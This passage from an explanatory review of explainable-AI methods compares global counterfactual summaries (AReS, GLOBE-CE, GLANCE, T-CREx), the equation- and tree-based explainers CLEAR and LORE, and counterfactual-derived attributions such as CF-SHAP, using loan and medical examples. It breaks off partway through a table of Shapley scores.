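Most counterfactual methods also treat features as if they changed independently. Suppose the applicant would put half of any extra income towards debts. A rise to £37,000 would then reduce the debts to £8,500, and the model's output would reach 0.50, so the advised income of £39,000 is £2,000 more than the applicant needs. But if the rise came from a new employer, the time in the job would fall from two years to zero, and even £39,000 might not be enough.

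*Algorithmic Recourse* (2020), by Karimi and colleagues, treats recourse as intervention for this reason. One specifies an action, uses a causal model of the features to work out the action's side effects, and checks the opaque model's output. This requires knowing how the features affect each other. None of the four summary methods below includes a causal model.

### Why averaging fails

The simplest summary would be the average of many individual changes. Suppose a model approves anyone for whom $x_1$ or $x_2$ is at least 1. Two applicants are at $(0,0)$, and a counterfactual method returns the change $(1,0)$ for one and $(0,1)$ for the other. The model would still refuse both applicants if they made the average change, $(0.5, 0.5)$, because the midpoint between two approved points can lie outside the approved region. The change $(1,0)$ would have worked for both applicants, but averaging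 doesn't produce it.

Averages also fail when people need changes of different sizes. If three applicants need raises of £2,000, £4,000 and £12,000, the average is £6,000, which is more than the first two need and less than the third needs.

Rawal and Lakkaraju tested whether people could use averages to detect bias. They built a model that required members of one racial group to change twice as many features as others. Some participants saw averages of individual changes, and others saw a summary from Rawal and Lakkaraju's own method, AReS (Actionable Recourse Summaries). Nine in ten AReS users noticed the bias, compared with two in ten of those who saw averages.

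The test favoured AReS, because the model was a set of rules in the AReS format. In follow-up studies with 36 more people, AReS still did better for a neural network (88.9% against 44.4%), but both groups scored 88.9% for a logistic regression. One would expect averages to do better there, because a logistic regression has a straight decision boundary, so the midpoint between two approved points is always approved.

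### Rules for subgroups

AReS produces a two-level set of rules. The outer level specifies a subgroup, and the inner level specifies what people in that subgroup should change.

1. Divide each numerical feature into bins, and list the conditions that enough people meet (at least 1% in the experiments), such as "age under 30" or "income £24,000–£32,000".
2. Combine the conditions into rules with three parts, for example "If age is under 30: if income is £24,000–£32,000, then change it to £40,000–£48,000."
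3. Apply each rule to the refused people who match it, and check how many the model then accepts.
4. Search for the set of rules $R$ with the highest total score:

$$\max_R\ \lambda_1 f_1(R)+\lambda_2 f_2(R)+\lambda_3 f_3(R)+\lambda_4 f_4(R)$$

Here $f_1$ is higher when the rules fail for fewer people, and $f_2$ is the number of refused people who match a rule. $f_3$ is higher when the rules change easier features, and $f_4$ is higher when they change features by less. The weights $\lambda$ set how much each term counts. In the experiments, a set could have at most 20 rules and 10 subgroups. Finding the best set exactly would take too long, so AReS uses an approximate search.

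Experts are supposed to compare features in pairs and say which is easier to change. Rawal and Lakkaraju generated these comparisons at random in their experiments, so their estimates of how hard features are to change don't reflect the difficulty in practice.

AReS was tested on three datasets with three models each. In eight of the nine combinations, following the rules reversed the model's decision for 72–100% of the people it had refused. In the ninth, a random forest for credit, the figure was 40%. The success rate levelled off at about 10 to 15 rules, a list short enough to read.

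Other researchers got much worse results. Rawal and Lakkaraju reported a 99% success rate for a neural network trained on COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, but Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023) got 51% in *GLOBE-CE*. On HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications with only numerical features, they got 2–5%.

The bins are probably a large part of the problem. Too few bins make the suggested changes unrealistic, and too many make the search too slow. Ley and colleagues (2022) found that one setting produced 119,708 candidate rules for a dataset of only 1,000 loan applicants. They developed a faster version, which took less than five minutes on HELOC to reach success rates that had taken the original over 18 hours.

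### One direction, with a distance for each person

GLOBE-CE (Global & Efficient Counterfactual Explanations) avoids bins by giving everyone the same direction of change and letting the distance vary:

$$x'_j = x_j + k_j\,\delta$$

where $x_j$ is person $j$, $\delta$ is the shared direction, and $k_j$ is the smallest multiple of it that gets person $j$ accepted. The steps are:

1. Generate many random changes, all with the same total cost.
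2. Apply each one to all the refused people, and keep the change that gets the most people accepted. This is $\delta$.
3. For each person, try about 1,000 multiples of $\delta$, starting from zero, and record the smallest that works.
4. If too many people remain refused, add another direction that helps as many of them as possible.

For the loan, the direction might be "earn £2,000 more and owe £1,000 less". The applicant would need 3.5 times this change, which would bring their income to £37,000 and their debts to £8,500. Someone closer to the decision boundary might need only half of it.

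Categorical features such as employment status can't change by degrees. Ley and colleagues proved that, for each such feature, a direction amounts to a list of if-then rules that all lead to the same category, and that more of these rules take effect as the multiple of the direction grows. In their example from German credit data, moving people to one account status got 81.2% of them accepted. Adding changes to the telephone and employment features raised this to 93.9%.

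Across four datasets and three types of model, one direction got 58–100% of refused people accepted, and three directions got 70–100%. Each run took less than 15 seconds.

GLOBE-CE gets this coverage partly by leaving information out of the summary. The direction alone shows which features to change and in what proportion, but not by how much. Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2024) object in *GLANCE* that turning a direction into specific advice can take as many separate actions as there are people. Ley and colleagues reply, in effect, that a chart of the distances is easy to read, unlike a long list of different directions.

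Their reply is reasonable for an auditor, who can, for example, compare how far men and women need to move. Ley and colleagues tested this with practitioners and analysed 16 responses. One model refused women more often, but the refused men needed larger changes on average. Seven of the eight GLOBE-CE users described this correctly, and none of the eight AReS users did. They attribute the difference to GLOBE-CE's figures on how many people each rule applied to. Fixed rules could include the same figures, so the result doesn't show that directions are better than rules.

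### A few fixed changes

GLANCE (Global Actions in a Nutshell for Counterfactual Explainability) returns a small number of fixed changes, such as "two more years of education". The user chooses how many. The main version works like this:

1. Group the refused people into many small clusters of similar people.
2. Use any local counterfactual method to find several different changes that would get the average member of each cluster accepted.
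3. Merge the two clusters that are closest, counting both how similar the people are and how similar their changes are. Pool their changes.
4. Repeat step 3 until only the chosen number of clusters remains.
5. From each cluster's pool, pick the change that works for the most members.

Comparing the changes as well as the applicants matters because two very different applicants may need the same change. But this comparison doesn't guarantee a good shared change. Suppose a model requires both $x_1$ and $x_2$ to be at least 1. An applicant at $(0,1)$ needs the change $(1,0)$, and one at $(1,0)$ needs $(0,1)$. The smallest change that works for both is $(1,1)$, which is larger than either applicant needs. GLANCE can only pick from the changes it found in step 2, so it would miss this one unless the local method had proposed it.

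Each person is meant to take the easiest of the final changes that works for them, but the list doesn't show which one that is. A second version of GLANCE solves this by using a decision tree to assign one change to each subgroup. An auditor can choose the features that define the subgroups, but GLANCE can also recommend them based on their overall importance to the model, so this version isn't entirely free of attributions.

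With four changes, the main version got at least 95% of refused people accepted in every combination of five datasets and three models. Kavouras and colleagues compared it with five other methods, including GLOBE-CE and a faster AReS. In 39 of 72 comparisons, it was at least as good on both coverage and cost, and better on one of them. It was worse in one comparison, and neither method was better overall in the other 32.

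High coverage could require large changes. Moving a numerical feature by a tenth of its range, or changing a category, has a cost of 1. For a boosted-tree model on HELOC, GLANCE got 99% of people accepted at an average cost of 20, equivalent to moving two features across their full range. Group-CF, a rival method, got only 78% accepted, but at a cost of 5.6.

### Regions to move into

*Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2024) presents T-CREx (Trees for Counterfactual Rule Explanation), a method that describes regions where the model usually gives the desired result but does not specify the exact change needed to reach them.

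1. Fit a surrogate decision tree to the opaque model's outputs. Each node of the tree corresponds to a box in the input space, such as "income above £38,000 and debts below £9,000". Every box must contain a minimum share of the data, for example 2%.
2. Keep the boxes in which the model gives the wanted result for at least, say, 90% of the people. Drop any box that lies inside a larger one that also qualifies. The remaining boxes are the rules.
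3. Extend the edges of the boxes across the whole input space, which divides it into cells. Everyone in a cell must change the same features to enter a given box.
4. For each cell, choose the box that requires the fewest features to change. If there is a tie, choose the box that contains more people.
5. Fit a second tree that merges cells with the same best box. The merged regions are "metarules", which specify who should follow which rule.

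To explain one decision, T-CREx finds the person's region and returns its rule. On a census dataset, two rules and five metarules covered everyone with a predicted low income. For an unmarried 45-year-old without a degree who works 35 hours a week, the rule required being married and having at least a bachelor's degree, while staying between 40 and 51 years old and working no more than 40 hours. An otherwise identical 55-year-old would also have to work at least 41 hours.

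The conditions on what must stay the same supply some of the context that attribution scores lack. Bewley and colleagues also count how often each feature appears in the rules, which is close to an attribution.

A stricter threshold in step 2 makes the rules more reliable but also narrower and more complicated. T-CREx also cannot rule out impossible changes. In a diabetes dataset, one rule required low blood glucose and an age of 30 or below. Six of the twelve people who received it already had low enough glucose, so they could meet the rule only by becoming younger.

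### How the methods compare in independent tests

*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, July 2026) contains the broadest comparison, a benchmark covering 14 counterfactual methods and 18 datasets. It used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each in turn. For the classification tasks, all methods explained the same two models, a logistic regression and a small neural network.

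AReS had a validity of only 0.17 on the Adult census dataset, so about one in six of its changes worked. Kavouras and colleagues had similarly found that the faster AReS helped 6–12% of people on that dataset. GLOBE-CE and GLANCE had perfect or nearly perfect validity in CEL, even though GLANCE could use only one group. T-CREx's successful changes were smaller and more plausible than GLANCE's, but it rarely succeeded.

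The result for T-CREx is surprising, given its threshold of about 90%. This is probably because the threshold applies to real people inside a box. Someone who changes just enough to enter the box ends up at its edge, where they may not resemble any real person, and the model may still predict a refusal.

Furman and colleagues say AReS did poorly because it searches for a single fixed change, whereas GLOBE-CE and GLANCE let the size of the change vary. They are right about GLOBE-CE, but AReS can return up to 20 different rules, and Kavouras and colleagues define GLANCE's changes as fixed. If the benchmark's version of GLANCE does let the size vary, its high validity has the same drawback as GLOBE-CE's. The summary would contain less information than a fixed rule, because each person would still need to find out how large a change to make.

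In *Unifying Perspectives*, an earlier study by an overlapping team, Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues (2024) also got different results. They measured a validity of 0.57 for single-group GLANCE on a wine dataset and 0.30 on images of handwritten digits, which is closer to what one would expect from a single fixed change. GLOBE-CE scored 1.00 on the wine data but 0.00 on the digits, so a single direction can fail completely. T-CREx scored between 0.79 and 1.00, but it needed 27 groups for HELOC and 91 for the digits. The two studies differ so much that the rankings probably depend heavily on the software and settings.

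### What a summary has to give up

Some of these trade-offs would remain even with perfect software. The three applicants described earlier need raises of £2,000, £4,000 and £12,000. Advising all of them to earn £12,000 more would get everyone a loan, but the average raise would be twice as large as necessary. Advising a raise of £4,000 would ask less of them but leave one person without a loan. Three separate recommendations would give each applicant the smallest sufficient raise, but the summary would be as long as the list of applicants. The advice "earn more" is short and correct for all three, but it leaves out the amounts.

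Each method leaves a different gap for the applicant to fill:

| Method | What the summary contains | What an applicant still needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| AReS | if-then rules for subgroups | whether the rule works in their case |
| GLOBE-CE | one or a few directions | how far to go |
| GLANCE, main version | a few fixed changes | which of the changes works for them |
| T-CREx | boxes, and who should aim for which | whether the model accepts the exact point they reach |

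Plausibility conflicts with coverage as well. Furman and colleagues note in *CEL* that a change shared by a group pushes its less typical members into regions with little data, where Laugel and colleagues would expect accidental pockets. T-CREx offers some protection because each of its boxes must contain real people, but it had low validity in the benchmark.

Counterfactuals can be summarised without attributions for an auditor who wants to know whether a model requires larger changes from women than from men. The auditor does not need individual advice, and GLOBE-CE's distances are well suited to the comparison. A refused applicant needs a specific change that works, and would be better served by a counterfactual computed for their own case.

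## The view that an explanation needs both an equation and counterfactuals

A refused loan applicant can act on a counterfactual for their own case without understanding why they were refused. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, argue that a satisfactory explanation of a prediction needs both an equation that describes how the model behaves near the case and counterfactuals that the equation supports. Their method, CLEAR, produces both. An older method, LORE, uses a small decision tree in place of the equation.

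### Woodward's requirement

The argument comes from the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation. On an earlier account, people explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the facts of the case. A well-known counterexample is John Jones, a man who regularly takes birth control pills. Every man who takes them avoids pregnancy, so we can deduce that Jones will too, but the pills don't explain why, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either.

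Woodward's account excludes such cases by requiring an explanation to show what would have happened if things had been different. To explain why a variable $Y$ has the value $y$, one must state the actual value of another variable, $X$, and give a generalisation that relates changes in $X$ to changes in $Y$. The generalisation must be at least approximately true and must yield $y$ for the actual value of $X$. It must also correctly predict a different value of $Y$ under at least one intervention, which is a change to $X$ from outside that affects $Y$ only through $X$.

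Intervening on a machine-learning model is easy, since anyone who can query it can enter a different income and leave the other features unchanged. White and d'Avila Garcez are concerned with what causes the model's output, whereas Karimi and colleagues' criticism of counterfactuals was about causes in the applicant's life.

*Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reviews the main counterfactual algorithms and concludes that they lack a causal theory and so produce spurious correlations. This is a fair warning to anyone who reads a counterfactual as a fact about the world, but it is too strong as a claim about the model, because changing an input and running the model again is an experiment on the model.

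### What a lone counterfactual leaves out

White and d'Avila Garcez give the example of a bank's model that refuses a loan to Mr Jones, a 45-year-old graduate who earns $32,000, but would have accepted him if he earned $35,000. Many different models fit this description. One might ignore his salary until it reaches $35,000. Another might accept him at $34,000 if he also enrolled on an MBA. The counterfactual doesn't show how important salary is compared with other features, how the output changes as salary rises, or whether salary interacts with anything else.

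The loan application from the earlier sections shows what an equation could add. If the model's output changes evenly between the four points in the table of queries, then near the applicant

$$\text{score}=0.20+\frac{i}{30}+\frac{d}{40}-\frac{i\,d}{1200}$$

where $i$ is extra income and $d$ is debt repaid, both in thousands of pounds (up to 15 and 8). Both of the earlier counterfactuals follow from this. The equation also answers questions for which nobody has computed a counterfactual. After repaying £4,000, for instance, the applicant would need about £6,700 more income. And it shows that an extra £1,000 of income is worth more than £1,000 of repaid debt, and that each helps slightly less in combination with the other. An attribution of −0.45 for income contains none of this.

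This argument is persuasive as a case for equations, but weaker as a case that counterfactuals don't explain, because Woodward requires only a generalisation that gets at least one intervention right. "The model refuses Mr Jones at $32,000 and accepts him at $35,000, other things being equal" meets that requirement. White and d'Avila Garcez concede that counterfactuals might count as causal explanations, though "at best, shallow" ones, so the disagreement is about depth. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals for people affected by a decision, and didn't set out to approximate the model.

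The two standard attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, both fall short of this requirement. A SHAP score isn't the effect of changing a feature's value. LIME fits an equation, but it leaves users to work out counterfactuals themselves and gives them no way to tell whether the results are right.

### How CLEAR works

*Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2019) describes the following steps for Counterfactual Local Explanations via Regression (CLEAR).

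1. Take one feature at a time. Move its value away from the original in regular steps, holding the other features fixed, until the model's class changes. This gives the feature's boundary value, if it has one within the permitted range. For the loan applicant's income, it is £39,000.
2. Generate 50,000 artificial cases and run the model on them.
3. Select about 200 of these that lie near the original case, with roughly equal numbers on each side of the decision boundary and close to it.
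4. Fit a regression to the selected cases, and force it to give the model's actual output for the original case. The equation can include squares of features and products of two features, and it can be linear or logistic.
5. Use the equation to estimate each boundary value. Set the output to the decision threshold, keep the other features at their original values, and solve for the remaining one.
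6. Report the difference between the estimated and the actual boundary value. This is the fidelity error.
7. Change the settings, such as the number of terms, and repeat until the equation is both accurate and readable enough.
8. Optionally, add the boundary points from step 1 to the regression data with extra weight, and fit the equation again.

Step 3 differs most from LIME, which gives the most weight to points closest to the original case. An applicant far from the boundary may have few heavily weighted neighbours on the other side, so LIME's equation can fit poorly where the decision changes. White and d'Avila Garcez think "local" should mean the whole region from the case to just beyond the boundary.

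Their worked example is a neural network that gives a patient from the Pima diabetes dataset a 0.69 probability of having diabetes. With the patient's blood pressure filled in, CLEAR's equation is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w}},\qquad w=-0.31\,G^2+1.73\,G-0.04$$

where $G$ is glucose, apparently in standard deviations from the average. The patient's value is 0.537, which gives $w=0.80$ and $P=0.69$. The boundary is at $P=0.5$, where $w=0$. Of the two solutions for $G$, CLEAR takes the one closer to the patient's value, which White and d'Avila Garcez give as 0.025. The estimated change in glucose is therefore −0.512. The search in step 1 found an actual change of −0.557, so the fidelity error is 0.045. (They print the squared term with a plus sign in one line and a minus sign in the next. Only the minus sign reproduces the probability of 0.69, but the solution is about 0.02 either way.)

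The equation was less accurate for another patient, whose predicted probability was 0.72. The errors were 0.37 for glucose, 0.17 for body mass index and 0.18 for age, and each time the equation underestimated the change needed. If the patient's glucose fell only as far as the equation's estimate, the model would still predict diabetes. But CLEAR's report lists the actual boundary values next to the estimates, so a reader can see how large the errors are.

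Unlike the measures of disagreement, a fidelity error compares an explanation with the model itself, so it can show which of two equations better predicts the effect of changing a feature.

### The comparison with LIME

White and d'Avila Garcez compared the two methods on five datasets, using a support vector machine for the iris data and neural networks for the rest. Each run covered 100 test cases, and they repeated each experiment 20 times with new artificial data. They counted an estimate as faithful if its error was below 0.25, which is a quarter of a standard deviation if all features are standardised. The percentages are the shares of boundary values that each method estimated faithfully.

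| Dataset | LIME | CLEAR without boundary points in the fit | CLEAR with boundary points in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 26% | 80% | 80% |
| Iris (flowers) | 30% | 80% | 99.8% |
| Pima (diabetes) | 20% | 57% | 77% |
| Credit (card default) | 12% | 39% | 55% |
| Breast cancer | 14% | 54% | 81% |
| Average | 20% | 62% | 79% |

CLEAR's average lead is 42 percentage points without the boundary points and 58 with them.

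The larger figure is hard to interpret because the points added to the regression are also used to score it, a problem the 42-point lead doesn't have. On the Pima data, about three boundary points joined some 200 others, and each had ten times the weight of an ordinary point. A regression will fit points more closely when they have more weight. White and d'Avila Garcez take the improvement as a sign that the added points make the data more representative of the relevant region. They may be right, but showing it would require boundary points that the regression hadn't used.

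LIME's developers didn't design it to estimate boundary values. White and d'Avila Garcez reply that the measure is appropriate for anyone who accepts Woodward's view of explanation. The result therefore depends on that view, which someone who uses LIME only to see which features matter could reject. But White and d'Avila Garcez also found errors that don't depend on it. In an example from LIME's online tutorial, the equation's output differed from the model's by more than 0.4 in about a fifth of explanations. On the credit data, LIME's estimate of the model's output for the case being explained was off by about 0.08. CLEAR avoids this error by forcing its equation to match the model's output for that case.

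Even without squared and product terms, CLEAR did much better than LIME, so much of its lead must come from the choice of data and from forcing the equation to pass through the case being explained. The extra terms, which are central to the philosophical argument, contributed less.

The score is a poor test of interactions because it is based on changing one feature at a time. Suppose someone deletes the last term of the loan equation. The boundary value for income is still £39,000, so the fidelity error is still zero. But for an applicant who earns £5,000 more and repays £6,000, the shortened equation gives 0.52 (accept), while the model gives 0.49 (refuse). White and d'Avila Garcez suggest, as future work, adding counterfactuals that change several features. Scoring the equation on these would also test how well it captures interactions.

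### Why the place of measurement matters

Ordinary measures of fit can look good even when the boundary estimates are poor. In one experiment on the Adult data, CLEAR's regressions explained 97% of the variation in the model's output (adjusted for the number of terms) and classified 98% of cases correctly, but only 59% of the boundary estimates were within 0.25.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, found a similar pattern with other local surrogates. He or she trained a neural network on artificial data with two features, chose 50 points on its decision boundary, and fitted a logistic surrogate around each. The surrogates matched the network less well close to the chosen points than over the whole neighbourhood, with average squared differences of 0.109 and 0.054. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than always guessing the average output, they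 scored 0.26 close by and 0.74 overall. Most of the sampled points were far from the one being explained, so they largely determined the overall score.

This supports measuring fidelity at particular points, though Burger didn't test CLEAR. Some newer work on surrogates doesn't measure fidelity this way. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) averages the error over 50,000 generated points, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses the share of variation explained in a generated neighbourhood.

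Burger also found that about 73% of the points generated by adding Gaussian noise to census records were impossible, such as those with negative capital gains. Preserving the correlations between features did not change this figure. CLEAR draws numerical features from a uniform distribution, which avoids impossible values if the distribution's limits exclude them. But it draws each feature separately, so it can still produce unlikely combinations, and its equation has to fit those too.

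### Long equations

The equation for the patient with the 0.72 probability has 11 terms besides the constant, including the squares of age and body mass index and the product of insulin and age. Shorter equations are less faithful. When White and d'Avila Garcez cut the maximum number of terms from 14 to 8, the share of faithful estimates fell from 80% to 35% on the Adult data and from 54% to 43% on the breast cancer data. Allowing more than 14 terms helped little.

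They offer two replies. One is that a user interested in only two features can have CLEAR fill in the patient's values for the rest. One example shrinks to

$$0.46+0.3\,\text{Glucose}+0.18\,\text{BMI}-0.05\,\text{BMI}^2$$

This does not reduce accuracy for that patient as long as the other features stay the same. Users can also remove terms and see how much fidelity drops.

The other reply, in the 2021 article by White and d'Avila Garcez, is that different people need different amounts of detail. A data scientist may want the full equation, partly because an odd term could show that the prediction is untrustworthy. A bank customer may need only a bar chart of the most important features and a few counterfactuals.

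This advice is sensible, but it weakens the original argument. The bar chart doesn't show how the output changes with each feature or how features interact, which is the same information that counterfactuals alone were said to lack. The customer would benefit from the equation only indirectly, because someone else could use it to check the chart. Whether customers would understand such a report is unknown. The 2019 paper left comprehension studies for later, and a 2023 paper on the image version still listed a user study as future work.

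### CLEAR for images

The image version, CLEAR Image, needs a second image to compare with the original. In *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination*, White, Ngan and colleagues (2023) worked with chest X-rays that a neural network had classified as showing fluid around the lungs. They used a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic images, to make a healthy version of each X-ray. CLEAR Image divides both versions into matching segments, replaces up to four of the original's segments at a time with healthy ones, and runs the classifier on each mixture. It then fits a logistic equation in which a segment counts as 1 if it comes from the original and 0 if it comes from the healthy version. In one X-ray, replacing segments 4 and 11 lowered the classifier's probability of disease to 0.43, and the equation gave 0.44.

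The equation can also show that a prediction has more than one sufficient cause. In another X-ray, the constant was −4.9 and the coefficient of segment 9 was 11.7. Adding only that diseased segment to the healthy image gives 6.8, which corresponds to a probability above 0.99. Segment 11 is also sufficient by itself. White and colleagues found this "overdetermination" in 17% of the X-rays. A linear equation like LIME's can't represent it, because two segments that each added 0.99 would together give a probability of almost 2. The earlier model that outputs the larger of two features is another example.

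CLEAR Image beat LIME and two other methods by an average of 27% in a test that compared the regions they highlighted on the X-rays with a doctor's markings. This is weak evidence of fidelity, since a classifier may rely on regions that a doctor would ignore. CLEAR Image's fidelity errors were low, but the circularity problem is worse than in the tabular version. In a preprint of the same paper, White, Ngan and colleagues (2021) list a weight of 200 for the counterfactual images in the regression, compared with ten in the tabular version, and they measure the errors on those same images.

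### A decision tree instead of an equation

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) describes LORE, which also gives a general description of the model near one case along with counterfactuals.

1. Start with many copies of the case and alter them over ten rounds by swapping values between copies and changing values at random. Keep the copies that score highest.
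2. Do this twice, to get one group with the same predicted class as the original and one with the other class. For the second group, the score of a candidate $z$ is $I[b(z)\neq b(x)]+1-d(x,z)-I[z=x]$, where $b$ is the opaque model, $d$ is the distance from the original $x$, and each $I$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise.
3. Fit a decision tree to both groups, about 1,000 cases in total.
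4. Follow the original case down the tree. The conditions along its path form the rule that explains the decision.
5. Find the paths that lead to the other class, and keep those with the fewest conditions that the original case fails. These are the counterfactual rules.

In one example from the LORE paper, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 applies for a loan. The rule refuses clerks aged 25 or under with an income of 900 or less. Four paths in the tree lead to acceptance. Two require one change each, either an income above 900 or a different kind of job. The other two require the applicant to be over 25 and to change something else, so LORE drops them.

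White and d'Avila Garcez say it is unclear how far LORE could meet Woodward's requirement, since it produces trees and not equations. But an equation isn't part of the requirement as they quote it. A tree also relates changes in the inputs to changes in the output, and its nested conditions express interactions in a form that most people can read. Its main shortcoming is that it gives only a class, so the clerk can't tell from the rule whether an income of 890 is nearly enough or makes no difference.

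The counterfactuals are less reliable than the tree as a whole. Across three datasets and three kinds of model, the tree scored 0.993 out of 1 for agreement with the model on the generated cases, and it gave the right class for the original case 96% of the time. But when Guidotti and colleagues made the smallest change that satisfied a counterfactual rule, the model agreed with the tree in only 59% of cases. As with T-CREx, the likely reason is that such a change ends right at the edge of a rule. Other ways of generating the neighbourhood did worse, at 35–50%.

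*Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023), which presents a rival method, also objects that LORE's generated data don't follow the original distribution and that its rules tend to be too complicated and inconsistent with SHAP values. The objection about generated data applies to CLEAR as well. The objection about complicated rules doesn't fit the original results very well, since the rules averaged about two conditions on German credit data. Inconsistency with SHAP isn't necessarily a fault, because the two methods measure different things.

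*Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2022) presents a later version of LORE that generates several neighbourhoods, fits a tree to each and merges the trees, so that the explanation depends less on chance. However, merging doesn't guarantee that a counterfactual will change the opaque model's decision. CLEAR's boundary search avoids this failure by querying the model at every step. LORE could also query the model with each counterfactual before showing it to an applicant, and move the counterfactual further past the edge of the rule if the decision didn't change.

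## The view that attributions should be computed from counterfactuals

CLEAR and LORE report counterfactuals next to an equation or a decision tree. Other hybrid methods compute one kind of explanation from the other. Most derive attributions from counterfactuals, but a few use attributions to find or shorten counterfactuals. Every Shapley attribution compares the case with a baseline, and for a refused loan applicant, applications that the bank would have accepted are a natural baseline.

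### Counting how often a feature changes

The simplest conversion is to generate several counterfactuals for one case and count how often each feature changes. Mothilal and Tan proposed this score. Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, write it as

$$\Psi_i=\frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{x'\in X'}\mathbb{1}[x'_i\neq x_i]$$

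where $X'$ is the set of counterfactuals for the case $x$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if feature $i$ has changed and 0 otherwise. The loan applicant has two counterfactuals, "earn £39,000" and "earn £36,000 and owe £6,000". Income changes in both and debts in one, so income scores 1 and debts 0.5.

Unlike Shapley scores, these numbers don't add up to a fixed total. Albini and colleagues (2023) correct this by dividing one unit of credit for each counterfactual equally among the features it changes. Income gets the whole unit from the first counterfactual and half from the second, for an average of 0.75, and debts get an average of 0.25.

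Frequency scores need no further queries to the model, and they are easy to put into words ("your income was different in every version we would have accepted"). But a change counts the same whether it is large or small, and whether or not the model responds to it. A feature the model ignores can score highly because it is correlated with one the model uses. Albini and colleagues (2022) note that this may be welcome in medicine, where correlated features can be interesting in themselves, but that loan applicants want to know why the model refused them.

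### Counterfactuals as the background dataset

CF-SHAP (Counterfactual SHAP), which Albini and colleagues (2022) introduced, keeps the Shapley formula and changes the background dataset. Ordinary SHAP compares everyone with the same background. CF-SHAP gives each person a background of their own counterfactuals:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D(x)}\bigl[f(x_S,\,x'_{F\setminus S})\bigr]$$

Here $D(x)$ is the set of counterfactuals for the case $x$, which supply the values of the features outside $S$.

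This changes what the scores measure. In one example from the CF-SHAP paper, a model rejects a case whose value on feature A is better than usual. Feature A appears to protect the case against rejection when the case is compared with the whole training set, but when it is compared with similar cases that the model accepted, feature A counts towards the rejection and matters more than the other feature. Using all accepted cases as the background would only partly solve the problem, because many accepted people are very different from the applicant. Someone with new accounts and no mortgage, for example, learns little from a comparison with long-standing customers who own their homes.

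Watson proposes, more generally, choosing the background that best serves the user's goals and beliefs. Albini and colleagues (2022) object that this proposal gives no concrete guidance on how to find that background.

For the loan applicant, the calculation takes one counterfactual at a time:

| Background | Income score | Debts score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| earn £39,000 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
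| earn £36,000 and owe £6,000 | −0.185 | −0.135 | −0.32 |
| both, averaged | −0.24 | −0.07 | −0.31 |

The sum in the last row is the gap between the applicant's output of 0.20 and the counterfactuals' average output of 0.51.

A Shapley score doesn't show which way a feature should move. Two people can have the same score for a feature when one needs to raise it and the other needs to lower it. CF-SHAP therefore adds a direction for each feature:

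$$\tau_i=\mathrm{sgn}\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D(x)}[x'_i]-x_i\bigr)$$

This is +1 if the counterfactuals have a higher value on average, −1 if lower, and 0 if there is no difference. The applicant's two counterfactuals average £37,500 in income and £9,000 in debts, so the advice is to raise income and lower debts.

The direction relies on an average, which causes the same problem here as in summaries of counterfactuals. Suppose an applicant has five credit accounts, and the model would accept the same application with either two or eight. The average is five, the number the applicant already has, so the direction is zero even though either change would lead to acceptance.

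Even when the direction is right, the scores and directions together don't form a counterfactual. If the applicant's income rose to the average of £37,500 and nothing else changed, the model's output would be 0.45, which is still a refusal. A bank that used CF-SHAP would have to show the applicant at least one of the counterfactuals as well.

### How CF-SHAP compared with ordinary SHAP

Albini and colleagues (2022) tested CF-SHAP on two lending datasets, HELOC and Lending Club, and on a dataset of wine ratings. They trained an XGBoost model on each. Their counterfactuals were the 100 most similar training cases with the other predicted class. They compared the results with SHAP scores based on three other backgrounds: the training set, the cases with the other label, and the cases with the other predicted class.

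For up to 4,000 rejected cases per dataset, they simulated a person who reads the explanation and acts on it. The person changes only the few features that contribute most to the rejection, in the directions the explanation indicates, until the model's decision changes. They rated an explanation as better if the person had to change those features less, and called this criterion counterfactual-ability. They measured the changes in quantiles, so moving from the 40th to the 50th percentile of income counts as 0.1.

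CF-SHAP led to the shorter route more often than each of the other methods on all three datasets. Its lead tended to grow as the simulated person changed more features. Its routes also tended to end near more real cases. These results held for two ways of dividing the person's effort among the features and for two distance measures. CF-SHAP took about as long as ordinary SHAP, between 0.6 and 2.6 milliseconds per case.

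The test has two weaknesses. The main score is the percentage of cases in which CF-SHAP did better minus the percentage in which it did worse, so it doesn't show how much distance CF-SHAP saved. More importantly, CF-SHAP had a direction for each feature in each case. SHAP provides no directions, so the researchers gave the other methods one direction per feature for the whole dataset, based on the feature's correlation with the label. Part of CF-SHAP's lead may therefore come from better directions rather than better attribution scores.

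### When counting and Shapley scores agree

Frequency scores and CF-SHAP can start from the same counterfactuals and give very different results. Albini and colleagues (2023) show this with a model that has six yes-or-no features:

$$F(x)=x_1\wedge\bigl(x_2\vee(x_3\wedge x_4)\bigr)$$

The output is 1 if $x_1$ is 1 and either $x_2$ is 1 or $x_3$ and $x_4$ are both 1. In this case all six features are 1, so the output is 1. The counterfactual sets the first five features to 0, which changes the output to 0.

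To find the Shapley scores, start from the counterfactual and restore the original values one at a time in random order. The feature that brings back the original output gets the credit. The last two features never make a difference, which leaves the 24 possible orders of the first four. In 14 of these, $x_1$ brings back the output. In 6 it is $x_2$, and in 2 each it is $x_3$ and $x_4$. (For $x_3$ to get the credit, $x_1$ and $x_4$ must already be back and $x_2$ must not be.)

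| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | $x_5$ | $x_6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
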